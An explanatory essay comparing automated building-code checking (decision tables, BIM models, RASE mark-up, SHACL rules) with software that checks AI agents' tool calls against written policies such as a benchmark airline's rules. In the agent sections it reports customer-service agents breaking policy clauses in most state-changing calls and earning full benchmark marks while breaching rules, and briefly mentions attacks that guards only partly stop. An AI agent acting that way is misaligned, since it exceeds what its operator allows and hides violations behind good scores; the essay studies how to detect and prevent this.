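# What automated building-code checking teaches about verifying AI agent plans

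## How building designs and agent actions are checked against written rules

Automated compliance checking means using software to decide whether a building design meets written regulations. Civil engineers began work on it in the 1960s. Companies that use AI agents now face a similar task. They give an agent written rules, such as an airline's terms for changing a booking, and want software that can stop the agent from breaking them. In both fields, people wrote the rules in ordinary prose for other people, and a program has to apply them to the facts of a particular case.

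### Plan review and the building model

Most buildings need official approval before construction starts. The designers check their own drawings against the building code and then submit them to a public authority, where a plan reviewer checks them again. Dimyadi and Amor (2013), in *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking*, describe this second check as a formal audit. Much of it consists of measuring and looking things up. In 2005, for example, Singapore's rules required every point in an apartment to be within 20 metres' travel of the nearest exit, and corridors to have a clear width of at least 1.5 metres.

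The case for automation rests on the weaknesses of manual checking. Lachmi Khemlani, in AECbytes' *CORENET e-PlanCheck* (2005), lists three: it takes a lot of labour, different reviewers read the same code differently, and reviewers rarely have time to check everything. Yi, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Linked-Data-Based Framework for Regulation Compliance Checking in Architectural Design*, add that when people disagree about what a clause means, the authority often returns the drawings, sometimes through several rounds of revision. So software only has to match a hurried and somewhat inconsistent human reviewer.

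Software can check very little in a conventional drawing, because the drawing is a set of lines with no record that four of them enclose a bedroom. A building information model (BIM) partly solves this by describing the building digitally as objects, such as walls, doors and rooms, with properties and relations. A door object, for example, can include its width, its fire rating and a link to the wall that holds it. Industry Foundation Classes (IFC) is the open standard format for exchanging these models, so a checker from one company can read a design made with another company's program.

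An IFC file holds the basic objects and their properties, and often little more. Khemlani cites a clause that exempts staircases with five or fewer risers from needing a handrail. The model will usually represent the staircase as a single volume, so the checking software has to work out how many risers it has and whether there is a handrail. Similarly, IFC represents an apartment only as a collection of spaces, with no exit or travel distance specified.

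### From decision tables to language models

Histories of the field usually start with Fenves (1966), *Tabular Decision Logic for Structural Design*. Steven Fenves, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, wanted a better way than flow charts to program complicated engineering decisions, and proposed decision tables. A decision table lists the relevant conditions, the possible combinations of true and false, and the action that follows from each combination. Fenves noted that the method depends on having "clear, precise rules defining engineering decisions", and this is still true.

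In 1969 Fenves and others put the American Institute of Steel Construction's specification into decision tables. According to Dimyadi and Amor, engineers used these tables as a design tool for at least 15 years. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers turned to expert systems, programs that apply a large stock of if-then rules. One of these, Australia's BCAider, was sold from 1991 until 2005. People had to update expert systems by hand whenever the regulations changed. Software vendors also wrote regulatory limits directly into their design programs, where users could not see or change them.

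Singapore made the most ambitious national attempt. Its Ministry of National Development launched CORENET, the Construction and Real Estate Network, in 1995. According to a 1996 government announcement on the website of IMDA, Singapore's infocomm regulator, the government planned for firms eventually to check their own designs, so that engineers would submit only the plans that needed a waiver. The first checker, BP-Expert, failed because, according to AECbytes, it worked from two-dimensional drawings, was proprietary, could not handle inconsistent data, and covered few clauses. Its replacement, e-PlanCheck, began in September 2000 and took IFC models as input. A software layer called FORNAX added information that IFC left out, such as the travel distance from the remotest point of each room to the apartment's exit. Developers in Norway and New York also built pilot checkers on FORNAX.

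According to *About Submission Portal*, an undated guide to Singapore's current CORENET X platform, the platform's Model Checker tests the quality of submitted files, and checks for regulatory compliance will be added gradually.

Commercial products emerged alongside the national projects. Solibri Model Checker, developed in Finland in 2000, started as a tool for finding faults in building models and became a general rule checker with a large library of ready-made rules. Alnuzha and Bloch (2025), in *The role of machine learning in automated code checking*, count it among the most advanced applications but call it a "black box" because users can adjust some settings but need programming skill and the vendor's help to change a rule's logic.

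In building-code checking, machine learning has mostly been used to turn written regulations into rules. Alnuzha and Bloch found 71 relevant publications, and more than 60% of those they reviewed dealt with interpreting regulatory text. Large language models are a recent addition. Yi and colleagues mention a 2024 system that used one to sort regulatory documents, but they encoded the clauses for their own 2026 checker by hand and left language models for future work. Developers of agent checkers have adopted language models faster. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model extracts candidate rules from a company's policy, then ordinary code tests them and enforces those that pass. For buildings, Alnuzha and Bloch see the most promise in a similar hybrid of machine learning and fixed rules.

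### Four stages, and one clause taken through them

Eastman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs*, examined five industrial checking systems, all of which took IFC models as input, and sorted their functions into four stages. Researchers still use the scheme:

- Rule interpretation turns a written clause into a form that a computer can execute.
- Model preparation gets the building data into a state in which the rule can use it.
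- Rule execution applies the encoded rule to the prepared data.
- Reporting tells people which objects passed, which failed and why.

Interpreting a rule involves not only translating it but also understanding its intent and gathering knowledge from the experts who work with it, according to Solihin and Eastman (2016). They complain that much of the research gives interpretation too little attention.

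Yi and colleagues encoded a simple requirement from the 2025 edition of China's residential code, under which a habitable room must have an area of at least 6.5 square metres. To interpret this clause, a person has to decide which objects it governs, which property it limits and where the limit falls. Yi and colleagues defined habitable rooms as a subclass of the IFC class for spaces, gave them a floor-area property and set the minimum so that a room of exactly 6.5 square metres passes. They wrote the rule in the Shapes Constraint Language, a web standard for stating conditions that data must satisfy.

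An add-in prepares the data inside Revit, a widely used program for creating building models. It finds the rooms, copies only the properties that the rules need, and labels each room with both its IFC class and its class in the regulatory vocabulary. For a bedroom measuring 2.4 by 2.6 metres, the prepared data would contain two statements: this object is a habitable room, and its floor area is 6.24.

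To execute the rule, the software finds every object of the right class and makes a single comparison for each. Here it compares the room's 6.24 with the required 6.5 and records a failure. The add-in then reports the failing value and the clause in a text file and a spreadsheet, and highlights the room in the model, where the architect can move a wall and run the check again.

Yi and colleagues tried the system on a design for two-family houses. They present a sample warning, "usableArea: Missing or 0", as a detected non-compliance, but it shows only that a value was absent or zero, not that any room was too small. If a checker reports a missing value in the same way as a cramped bedroom, the architect has to find out which problem occurred. The warning also refers to usable area, while their published rule refers to floor area. Deciding which area the clause means requires interpreting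 the rule, which arithmetic cannot do.

### Agents, policies and one airline rule

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions. Most current agents consist of a language model connected to software functions. One kind of action is a tool call, in which the agent calls a function with stated arguments, such as a reservation number for a function that cancels reservations. The policy is the organisation's written rules for its agent. A plan is the sequence of actions the agent proposes before carrying them out, and a trace is the record of what it has done and observed so far. A checker can examine a whole plan in advance or each tool call as the agent attempts it.

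Companies commonly put the policy into the agent's instructions and rely on the language model to obey it. Yu and colleagues tested this with an airline agent running on a 26-billion-parameter model, which is small by 2026 standards. Of the calls that would change the database, 66.3% broke the policy clauses that the researchers had encoded. The figure fell to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of one clause, about asking the customer for confirmation, so nearly half of the measured violations depended on the interpretation of that clause. At either rate, the agent clearly needs some outside check.

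The airline policy in that study comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) and was written for a fictional carrier. One of its rules is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." According to the policy, the booking software does not enforce this rule, so the agent has to. In the paper's example, a customer with a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles asks to fly to San Francisco instead. If the agent attempted the change, the software would not block it.

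The sentence is harder to interpret than it looks, because elsewhere the policy lets every customer, including those with basic economy tickets, change cabin class while keeping the same flights. Of the six functions that can change the database, one updates flights and none is specifically for cabin class, so a rule that blocked the flight-update function for all basic economy tickets would probably refuse upgrades that the policy allows. Refusing something permitted is called a false block, and letting through something forbidden is called a missed violation. A more careful encoding blocks the call when two predicates (conditions that are true or false of the facts) are both true: the ticket is basic economy, and the flights in the call differ from those already booked.

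The facts for those predicates come from the trace, much as the facts about a room come from the building model. Earlier in the conversation, the agent looked up the reservation, and the database returned a record with the cabin class and the time of booking. The checker that Yu and colleagues built accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the outcome doesn't change if the agent wrongly states that the ticket is ordinary economy. If the agent had never looked up the reservation, the cabin class would be missing, much as the area was missing from the house design.

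Running the check then takes microseconds, and the call never reaches the database. A good report to the agent names the rule and the fact that triggered it, because the agent may have a permitted way to help. In Yao and colleagues' example, the agent found one without a checker. The customer had booked 21 hours earlier, and the policy allows anyone to cancel within 24 hours, so the agent offered to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer chose just to cancel. A checker could also have examined "cancel, then book" as a plan, but the first step changes the facts for the second, whereas a building design doesn't change during review.

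### τ²-bench, a common test for agents with policies

Several studies of agents under written policies use the same customer-service test, τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built by extending Yao and colleagues' original. It has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In each task, the agent receives a policy and a set of functions for reading and changing a mock database. The airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

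A second language model plays the customer from a script. In one airline script, the customer wants two seats on a particular flight for at most $500 and will drop the second passenger only if the price is higher. In the telecom tasks, the customer can also call functions, and the agent must guide the customer through steps such as turning off a phone's airplane mode. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found that in 13 of them, the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task.

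Scoring is based mainly on results. In the original test, a run scores one point if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent has told the customer every required fact, and zero otherwise. Barres and colleagues added further criteria, such as whether the phone has service at the end or whether the agent made particular calls, and each task uses some of them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes airline scoring as still based on the final database and the required facts. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the test, instead describes scoring based on correct tool calls and goals that a grading model assesses, so two published airline scores may not measure quite the same thing.

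Because a customer-service agent has to be right every time, Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, written pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* recorded runs, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four scores 0.75 on pass^1, 0.5 on pass^2 and zero on pass^4.

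An agent can score highly without following the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could process a return without the confirmation the policy requires and still receive full marks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports an audit of 1,368 retail runs that looked for such cases. In 17 runs the agent opened product records before establishing who the customer was, which the researchers counted as a breach, and 13 of those runs earned the full reward. The number is small, but anyone who wants to know how often an agent breaks its rules has to inspect the trace as well as the score.

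The answer keys have had problems too. A leaderboard page at Princeton, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, including wrong answers and contradictions in the policy. A later release, τ³-bench, added a banking domain and, according to EvalScope's *tau2_bench*, more than 75 task fixes. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the release had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, and that the agent was supposed to allow a workaround in one task but refuse it in another, though the same clause governed both. The maintainers had settled each case through the customer's script without changing the clause. Plan reviewers face a similar difficulty when they read one building code in two ways.

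### Why one clause is easy and a whole code is not

A program can check the area of a room with one comparison, and in the 1970s engineers were already using programs to check steel frames against much more complicated rules. But Alnuzha and Bloch (2025) conclude that a comprehensive and highly automated system for a wide range of regulations "remains a distant goal". They say that checking a design against every rule that applies to it is still slow manual work.

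Amor and Dimyadi (2021), in *The promise of automated compliance checking*, are more hopeful. They judge that the approaches have become commercially viable after more than fifty years of development, and they point to open standards for describing both buildings and codes. But they also find gaps in every stage before the results are reported. Models need better quality control and more added data, AI translations of codes need quality assurance, and the software that executes rules handles performance-based requirements poorly, which state a result to achieve instead of a dimension to measure. The two assessments are compatible if we distinguish checking some clauses, which firms can already buy software to do, from checking a whole code. The industry's fragmentation and reluctance to adopt new technology explain part of the delay, but not why so many technical problems remain.

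Developers of agent checkers have so far worked mostly with short policies and a handful of functions, and their early results are good. It is not yet known whether they will run into the obstacles that slowed building checkers. No study appears to have tested a method or finding from building-code checking on agents, so any prediction based on buildings is an inference. Both kinds of checking have the same four stages, which is a reason to expect similar problems in similar places, but a lesson from buildings deserves confidence only where evidence from agents independently supports it.

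## Deciding which clauses a machine can check

Interpreting a building rule took up to 30% of the work of implementing it on Singapore's e-PlanCheck, according to *A knowledge representation approach in BIM rule requirement analysis* (Solihin and Eastman, 2016). A team that starts at the first page of a building code can spend that effort on clauses that no program could decide, or that depend on facts missing from the building model. It takes less work to sort the whole rulebook first and note what a check of each clause would need.

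### Four classes of building rule

*Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development* (Solihin and Eastman, 2015) sorts rules by the data and computation a check needs rather than by subject matter. A fire rule and an accessibility rule can therefore belong to the same class.

- Class 1 rules need one value, or a few, that the model states explicitly. For example, each riser in a staircase must be between 100 and 180 millimetres high.
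- Class 2 rules need a value that software can easily derive from the stated ones. If every space of 50 square metres or more must have at least two doors, the software has to work out which doors belong to each space and count them.
- Class 3 rules need an extended data structure, which often means shapes that the designer never drew. To check that a wheelchair can turn, the software has to construct a circle 1,525 millimetres across and find somewhere on the floor where it fits.
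- Class 4 rules need a "proof of solution". The rule states a result, and the applicant has to show that the design achieves it. BREEAM, a British scheme for rating sustainable buildings, awards one credit if a thermal simulation shows that occupied rooms stay within a published temperature range.

The first three examples come from *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026), and the thermal one from *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings* (Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues, 2022). A machine may still be able to check class 4 clauses. Zhang and colleagues report that Solihin and Eastman thought this depends on whether the applicant's evidence is acceptable. For instance, a program could confirm that the simulated temperatures are in range, while an engineer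 judges whether to trust the simulation.

A clause's class also depends on what data the building model contains. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a class 1 or class 2 rule can become as hard to check as one from a higher class if the model lacks the property it needs. If nobody recorded the riser height, for example, the software has to measure it from the shape of the staircase. So a team should classify clauses using the models that architects actually submit, and reclassify them if the modelling requirements change.

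The four classes also leave out vagueness. One English hospital guideline requires a "touchdown base", a small workstation where staff stand or perch on a stool, to be recessed "sufficiently" from circulation routes. "Sufficiently" has open texture, meaning that its wording does not settle every case. Zhang and colleagues note that once an expert has set the required depth of the recess, the check is a simple measurement. A sorter therefore needs to judge separately whether each clause's meaning is clear enough and how much computation it takes to check.

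### What six hospital regulations contain

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what a format for encoded rules must be able to express. They analysed six documents that apply to hospitals in England, from the Building Act 1984 to detailed design guidance and BREEAM, and identified 18 capabilities. They consider 16 of them necessary:

| What the capabilities concern | Necessary capabilities |
|---|---|
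| Parts of a rule | requirement, applicability, choice between subjects, exception, definition, outcome, logical connectives |
| Computation | simple comparison, algorithm, simulation |
| Relations between rules | precedence between documents, cross-references |
| Practical use | ease of use, a shared dictionary of terms, independence from the rule engine, independence from the building data format |

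The other two, conciseness and ease of translation into another format, are only desirable.

A requirement that looks like class 1 can be much harder to check once its context is included. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "escape distance to be less than 35 m", but that limit might apply only to spaces for more than 60 people, only in classrooms and lecture theatres, and only where there is no alternative means of escape. Those conditions may be in a neighbouring paragraph, a heading or another volume. A program that ignores them will fail good designs and pass bad ones. The documents can also contradict each other, as the hospital guidance and the general accessibility guidance do in places, so someone has to establish which takes precedence.

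A checker also needs results other than pass and fail. If a building model does not show whether a shower seat is adjustable, Zhang and colleagues want the checker to return "unknown", because a "fail" would often be wrong. When guidance is only advisory, a warning is more suitable than a failure.

They derived the list from their reading of the documents and suggest that interviews with experts could refine it. The list works well as a checklist for choosing a rule format, but it does not show what share of clauses a simpler format would cover.

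People can also mark a clause as uncheckable when a machine could check it. Zhang and colleagues write that in their experience with CORENET and with RASE, a method of marking up regulatory text, rules thought to be uncheckable frequently turned out to be checkable. One example is "All patient rooms shall be visible from the nurse station". The word "the" implies that each room already has its own station, which greatly simplifies the check. Zhang and colleagues give examples but no count, so it's hard to know how often this happens. Still, the examples are a good reason to have a second person review every clause marked "uncheckable".

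### Easy clauses and honest denominators

Most published prototypes cover a small, hand-picked part of a code. Yi and colleagues, whose room-area check appeared earlier, encoded "a subset of clear and quantitative requirements" to show that their workflow was feasible. That is a reasonable way to start, but we can learn very little from their success about the clauses in China's residential code that aren't clear and numerical.

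Much of the field shows the same preference. Solihin and Eastman observed in 2016 that the first phase of a national project usually covers mostly simpler rules, from class 1 and part of class 2. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers have dismissed rules about things that IFC does not represent explicitly, such as escape routes. Fuchs and colleagues did include six class 3 rules among their 16, but they took all 16 from rules that Solibri could already check, because they needed its results as an answer key.

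A clause can count as encoded even when the encoding leaves out the hard part. *In Search of Open and Practical Language-Driven BIM-Based Automated Rule Checking Systems*, by Solihin, Dimyadi and Lee, discusses a Korean clause that limits the walking distance from a living room to the nearest stairs. The basic limit is 30 metres, rising to 50 for fireproof buildings, with different limits for some apartment blocks and automated factories. One encoding, for the general-purpose rule engine Drools, reads the walking distance as a ready-made property of the floor and compares it with 50. This works only if someone has already found the route, which is the difficult geometric step. Solihin and colleagues concluded that geometry and spatial reasoning were among the widest gaps in the rule languages they reviewed.

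A better way to report progress is to use the whole rulebook as the denominator:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{requirements that the software checks in full}}{\text{all requirements in the rulebook}}$$

The Korean clause could count as one requirement or as five, so the team should split compound clauses before counting. It should count a requirement as checked only if the software can also obtain the facts it needs, and it should list partly checked requirements separately. It should also report how many sentences it left out of the denominator and why.

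Agent research offers an unusually complete example. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) went through the τ²-bench policies sentence by sentence and identified 120 candidate requirements. They excluded 69 that only gave information or concerned something outside the agent's control. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 42 of the remaining 51, and they wrote those checks. The checks cover 82% of the requirements, or 35% of the original candidates. The 82% is the fairer figure, since there is nothing to enforce in a sentence that only describes a customer's profile, but reporting both shows how much the result depends on the exclusions.

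Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) in three policies. This probably overstates what a typical company could expect, because the researchers selected for checkability before they measured it. In their review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, 49 gave the agent no safety or security rules and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five had checkable rules that applied across tasks, and two of the three policies came from those five. A language model drafted the third, for a medical-records assistant, and its instructions included writing verifiable rules. Still, the researchers regard 74% as a lower bound for these three policies, because other engineers might find checks that they missed.

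Results from a running checker need the same caution, because they cover only the encoded clauses. The checker that Yu and colleagues built cut the share of airline calls that broke an encoded clause from 66.3% to 2.6%. The other 97.4% may still have broken clauses that the researchers had not encoded.

### Sorting an airline policy

An agent's clauses can usefully be sorted by where the deciding fact comes from: the arguments of the call, the company's stored records, or the order of events in the trace. If none of these is enough, someone has to make a judgement. The table does this for eight clauses paraphrased from Yao and colleagues' airline policy.

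| Clause | What decides it | What the checker would do |
|---|---|---|
| All flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class | Arguments | Compare the cabins requested in the call |
| The customer must pay for a flight change with one gift card or credit card | Arguments and records | Count the payment methods, then look up the card in the customer's profile |
| New flights must keep the original origin and destination | Records | Compare the new route with the booked one |
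| Customers can add checked bags but not remove them | Records | Compare the new number of bags with the stored number |
| Only silver or gold members, insured customers and business passengers can receive compensation | Records | Look up membership, insurance and cabin |
| The agent must obtain the user and reservation IDs before changing a flight | Order of events | Look for earlier lookups of the same customer and reservation |
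| An insured customer can cancel if the insurance covers the reason | Records and judgement | Look up the insurance, then assess the reason |
| The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks | Judgement | Decide whether the customer's words amount to a request |

Code could fully check the first six clauses. These clauses were picked to illustrate the categories, so they don't show how much of the whole policy code could check. The cabin clause may not need a check, because the agent can't break it if the function accepts only one cabin class per reservation.

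The insurance clause should be counted as only partly checked when a team encodes just the easy half. In *Soteria* (2026), a formula for the cancellation rule permits the call if the reservation has insurance, but doesn't test the reason for cancelling. An insured customer could therefore cancel for a reason the insurance doesn't cover, and the check would miss the violation.

Some clauses belong in several categories. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* quotes one that lets the agent offer a certificate to a customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel. The certificate is worth $50 per passenger, and the agent must confirm the facts and make the change before offering it. Code can calculate the amount from the record and confirm that the change came first, but deciding whether the customer has complained about a delay requires interpretation.

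Solihin and Eastman's classes partly apply here. Looking up a membership level is a class 1 check, and multiplying $50 by the number of passengers is class 2. The airline clauses here don't need geometry like that of class 3, because the company already keeps its facts in a structured database. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that simple validation of calls was enough for 81% of the enforceable τ²-bench requirements. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements across their three policies needed more elaborate methods, such as formal rules about the order of calls.

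The building-code classes don't cover the order of events, because a plan reviewer receives a finished design. They also treat all the data as one model, whereas an agent checker has to separate what the agent requests from the information the company holds. A list of permitted functions is not enough. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which every violation used a permitted function, so a checker had to look at the arguments, resources and context.

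The boundaries between the agent categories are debatable too. Hong and colleagues say code can't enforce a rule about collecting the customer's details before the trip details, although the rule looks much like the ID clause in the table. The difference is probably that an agent collects those details in conversation, while a lookup leaves a clear entry in the trace.

### Whether language models make sorting unnecessary

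A language model can read every clause, including the vague ones, so one could skip the sorting and have a model judge each action against the entire policy. This objection to sorting has become stronger as models have improved. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the τ²-bench agent, the share of runs with a violation fell from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

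But a model cannot get missing facts from reading a clause. It cannot determine which reasons the insurance covers, for example, unless someone gives it the terms. Where the facts are available and the clause is clear, ordinary code gives the same answer every time and uses almost no compute. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival system in which a language model reads the conversation before each state-changing call. It made 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated conversations and increased the average running time by 74%. Using a model this way seems a poor choice for simple comparisons, such as whether three bags are fewer than four.

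A separate guard can help. Shang and colleagues trained one that reduced the success rate of attacks by 40–44% compared with giving the agent the policy and relying on it to comply. More than half of the attacks that worked without the guard would still have worked with it, so a company with a clause it must not break should find out whether code can enforce that clause.

Language models may be more useful for writing the checks. Fuchs and colleagues had a language model write Python functions to check their 16 building rules, using 12 building models and correcting the functions against known answers. This produced reusable functions where architects had modelled the data consistently. Rules that needed extra geometric constructions were still difficult. Solihin and Eastman had put such rules in class 3 in 2015, so their classes were still a fair guide to where a 2026 language model would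 struggle.

A model could also sort the clauses first, with a person reviewing the result. The airline might then have code compare the bags, a model judge whether the customer asked for compensation, and an employee handle disputed insurance claims. These methods differ in cost and error rate, so the airline still has to decide which one to use for each clause.

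## Translating a clause into an executable rule

Once a team decides that software should check a clause, someone has to write the rule. Engineers have developed several formats for these rules, which differ in who can write and read them and in what they can express.

A Norwegian accessibility standard limits the slope of an access route for pedestrians or wheelchair users to 1:20, or one metre of rise for every 20 metres of length. A route shorter than 3 metres may be steeper, up to 1:12. *Capturing Normative Constraints by Use of the Semantic Mark-up RASE Methodology* (Hjelseth and Nisbet, 2011) uses this clause to demonstrate the RASE format.

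### Working out what the clause means

The wording of a clause often leaves out most of what a program needs. Solihin and Eastman show this with the hospital rule that all patient rooms must be visible from the nurse station. The rule is only ten words long, but a programmer would have to ask:

- Must the station be on the same floor as the room?
- Does "visible" mean a clear straight line from the station to the room's door or window?
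- Does that line start at the centre of the station or at the desk?
- Which objects can block it?
- How much of the room must a nurse be able to see?

Solihin and Eastman suggested answers to most of these. They limited the rule to one floor, drew lines of sight to doors, windows and other openings, and added a calculation of how much of the room's volume is in view. The rule gives no minimum for that volume, so a hospital expert would have to supply one.

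They recorded their answers in a conceptual graph, a type of diagram that John Sowa proposed in 1976. Boxes stand for things, such as a room or a door, and ovals stand for relations between them. Solihin and Eastman added diamonds for functions and shading for facts that software has to derive. An analyst draws a graph in four steps:

1. Identify the main object that the clause governs.
2. Split the clause into sub-rules that can stand alone.
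3. List the constraints on each object, including constraints within constraints.
4. Connect the objects with relations and functions until the meaning is clear.

The simplest hospital graph connects the two rooms with a single function called "visibility", which leaves all the programmer's questions unanswered. The analyst replaces that function with more detailed ones until the programmer no longer has to guess. A graph of the Norwegian clause would link the access route to its slope and length, and put the 1:12 limit inside a dashed frame that marks an exception.

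A clause from Singapore's fire code shows how many decisions translation can involve. It bans discharge pipes from places where they could create a hazard, such as above a drinking-water tank, a transformer or switchgear. In Solihin and Eastman's graph, the software constructs an imaginary box below each pipe and checks whether any of this equipment is inside it. The clause doesn't give the size of the box. It also lists the equipment only as examples, but the graph treats them as the full list. Solihin and Eastman then reversed the check, because a building has far fewer tanks and transformers than pipes and it is quicker to construct a box above each piece of equipment and look for pipes.

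Solihin and Eastman compared these graphs with working code for two rules and found a close match. They say rule experts can understand the graphs after a little training, but they don't report testing whether experts read them correctly. The alternative to the graphs was prose documentation like that of Singapore's e-PlanCheck, which led to many misunderstandings when one team handed work to another.

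A graph leaves the detailed algorithms to the programmer, and it can't make a vague clause precise. One American courthouse guideline requires "convenient access" from the judge's chambers to the courtrooms, and the graph of that rule has a question mark for the maximum distance.

### Decision tables

Decision tables, which Fenves applied to structural design rules in 1966, suit clauses whose conditions are already clear. The Norwegian clause needs four conditions:

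| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access route for pedestrians or wheelchair users? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slope at most 1:20? | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shorter than 3 metres? | – | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slope at most 1:12? | – | – | Yes | No | – |
| **Result** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A dash means the answer makes no difference. Four yes-or-no conditions have $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Column 1 covers eight, column 2 covers four, columns 3 and 4 cover one each, and column 5 covers two. Each combination appears exactly once, so the table has no gaps or contradictions. A building official can write such a table, or check one for gaps, without knowing how to program.

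The main drawback is size, because each extra condition doubles the number of combinations. If "unknown" is also a possible answer, four conditions have $3^4 = 81$ combinations. Nisbet, Ma and Aksenova (2022) met this problem in *Presentations of RASE Knowledge Mark-up* when they converted building rules into DMN, a business-rule language built around decision tables. DMN does not directly support "unknown" as a truth value, so they had to list the possibilities in truth tables, and the result was often very long.

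A decision table also doesn't specify how to evaluate its conditions. It can include the condition that the slope is at most 1:20, but a separate program has to measure the slope. Relations among many objects are also hard to express in a table, such as a requirement that every bedroom have a route to some exit.

### RASE mark-up

RASE lets an expert work directly on the regulation. The expert highlights phrases in the text and gives each one of four roles:

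- A **requirement** states what must be true, usually with "shall" or "must".
- An **applicability** phrase narrows the rule's scope.
- A **selection** phrase widens the scope by naming an alternative subject.
- An **exception** states when the requirement does not apply, as "unless" does.

Each short phrase then becomes a test of some property of an object. Hjelseth and Nisbet marked up the slope clause as follows, with the tests slightly simplified here:

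| Phrase | Role | Test |
|---|---|---|
| access route | Applicability | The space is used for access |
| pedestrians | Selection | Its users include pedestrians |
| wheelchair users | Selection | Its users include wheelchair users |
| not steeper than 1:20 | Requirement | The slope is at most 1:20 |
| less than 3 metres | Applicability, within an exception | The length is under 3 metres |
| not more than 1:12 | Requirement, within an exception | The slope is at most 1:12 |

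The expert also marks the whole second sentence as an exception. That sentence has no word such as "unless", so someone has to notice that it relaxes the requirement in the sentence before it.

A design can pass a marked-up rule in four ways: an applicability test is false, all the selection tests are false, an exception holds, or all the requirements are true. In symbols, with one letter for each role,

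$$\text{pass} = \lnot(A_1 \land A_2 \land \dots) \lor \lnot(S_1 \lor S_2 \lor \dots) \lor (E_1 \lor E_2 \lor \dots) \lor (R_1 \land R_2 \land \dots),$$

leaving out any role that the clause doesn't use. In the slope clause, the exception holds only if the route is under 3 metres long *and* its slope is at most 1:12. The "and" is essential. If software treated the exception like the main rule, a 10-metre ramp with a slope of 1:8 would satisfy it just by being too long for it to apply, and the ramp would pass.

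Nisbet and colleagues recommend that the checker track three values: true, false and unknown. Suppose the building model doesn't include the lengths of access routes. A route with a slope of 1:25 passes at any length and one with a slope of 1:8 fails at any length, but the result for a 1:15 route is unknown because it depends on the length. The architect would need to supply the length only for the 1:15 route.

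Nisbet and colleagues say the regulation's authors or other subject experts are the best people to write RASE, because they can resolve ambiguities. Other experts can review the coloured text, or read a prose version that software generates from the logic. Hjelseth and Nisbet admit that this prose, though correct, is hard to read. Nisbet, who developed the RASE software, and colleagues report that experts find marking up text natural. The two papers mainly offer worked examples as evidence, so it is hard to judge how well experts would do without help. *Design and development of digital compliance workbench* (Nisbet, Zhang and Çıdık, 2024) describes 15 years of experimental tools intended to let such experts create and run checks themselves.

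RASE organises a clause's logic but does not supply the calculations. The Norwegian standard also says that obstacles must not reduce the width of the route. The mark-up reduces this to one property, "obstructed", which must be false, but a programmer still has to write the code that finds obstructions. If a sentence is unclear, Hjelseth and Nisbet suggest redrafting it openly before marking it up. They would leave a principle such as "environmentally friendly" for a professional to judge.

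Software can run RASE directly or convert it into another format. For example, Nisbet and Zhang, in *Semantic rules for generating SPARQL from semantic mark-up*, convert RASE into SPARQL, a query language for linked data. Experts can then review the rule separately from the program that runs it.

### SHACL

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), which Yi and colleagues used for their room-area rule, is much closer to computer code. A SHACL rule is a "shape" that data about a certain class of object must match. The Norwegian clause could look like this:

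```
:AccessRouteRule a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass :AccessRoute ;
    sh:or ( :GentleRoute :ShortRamp ) .

:GentleRoute sh:property
    [ sh:path :slope ; sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxInclusive 0.05 ] .

:ShortRamp sh:property
    [ sh:path :length ; sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxExclusive 3.0 ] ,
    [ sh:path :slope ; sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxInclusive 0.0834 ] .
```

The first shape applies to every access route and accepts either a gentle route, with a slope of at most 0.05 (1:20), or a short ramp, which must meet two conditions. As a decimal, 1:12 is 0.08333..., so the rule's author has to round it up slightly, or a ramp of exactly 1:12 would fail.

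The instruction `sh:minCount 1` requires at least one value, so a route with no recorded slope fails in the same way as a route that is too steep. Without this instruction, a route with missing data would pass, because SHACL would have nothing to compare with the limit. SHACL has no third result for "unknown", so a developer who wants to separate missing data from real violations has to write another rule.

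Someone who knows web data standards has to write the SHACL shapes. Yi and colleagues designed their Revit add-in so that architects could use the results without learning SHACL, but a fire officer would probably struggle to review the code above. SHACL can compare a ramp's slope with a limit, but it needs other software for geometry, such as calculating that slope from the ramp's shape.

### The airline clause as a rule for an agent

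RASE also fits the airline clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", although nobody appears to have tested RASE on agent policies. The mark-up has to include the policy's separate permission to change cabin:

| Source | Role | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Basic economy flights" | Applicability | The reservation's cabin class is basic economy |
| "cannot be modified" | Requirement | The agent's call does not update the flights |
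| Permission to change cabin, elsewhere in the policy | Exception | The flights in the call are the ones already booked |

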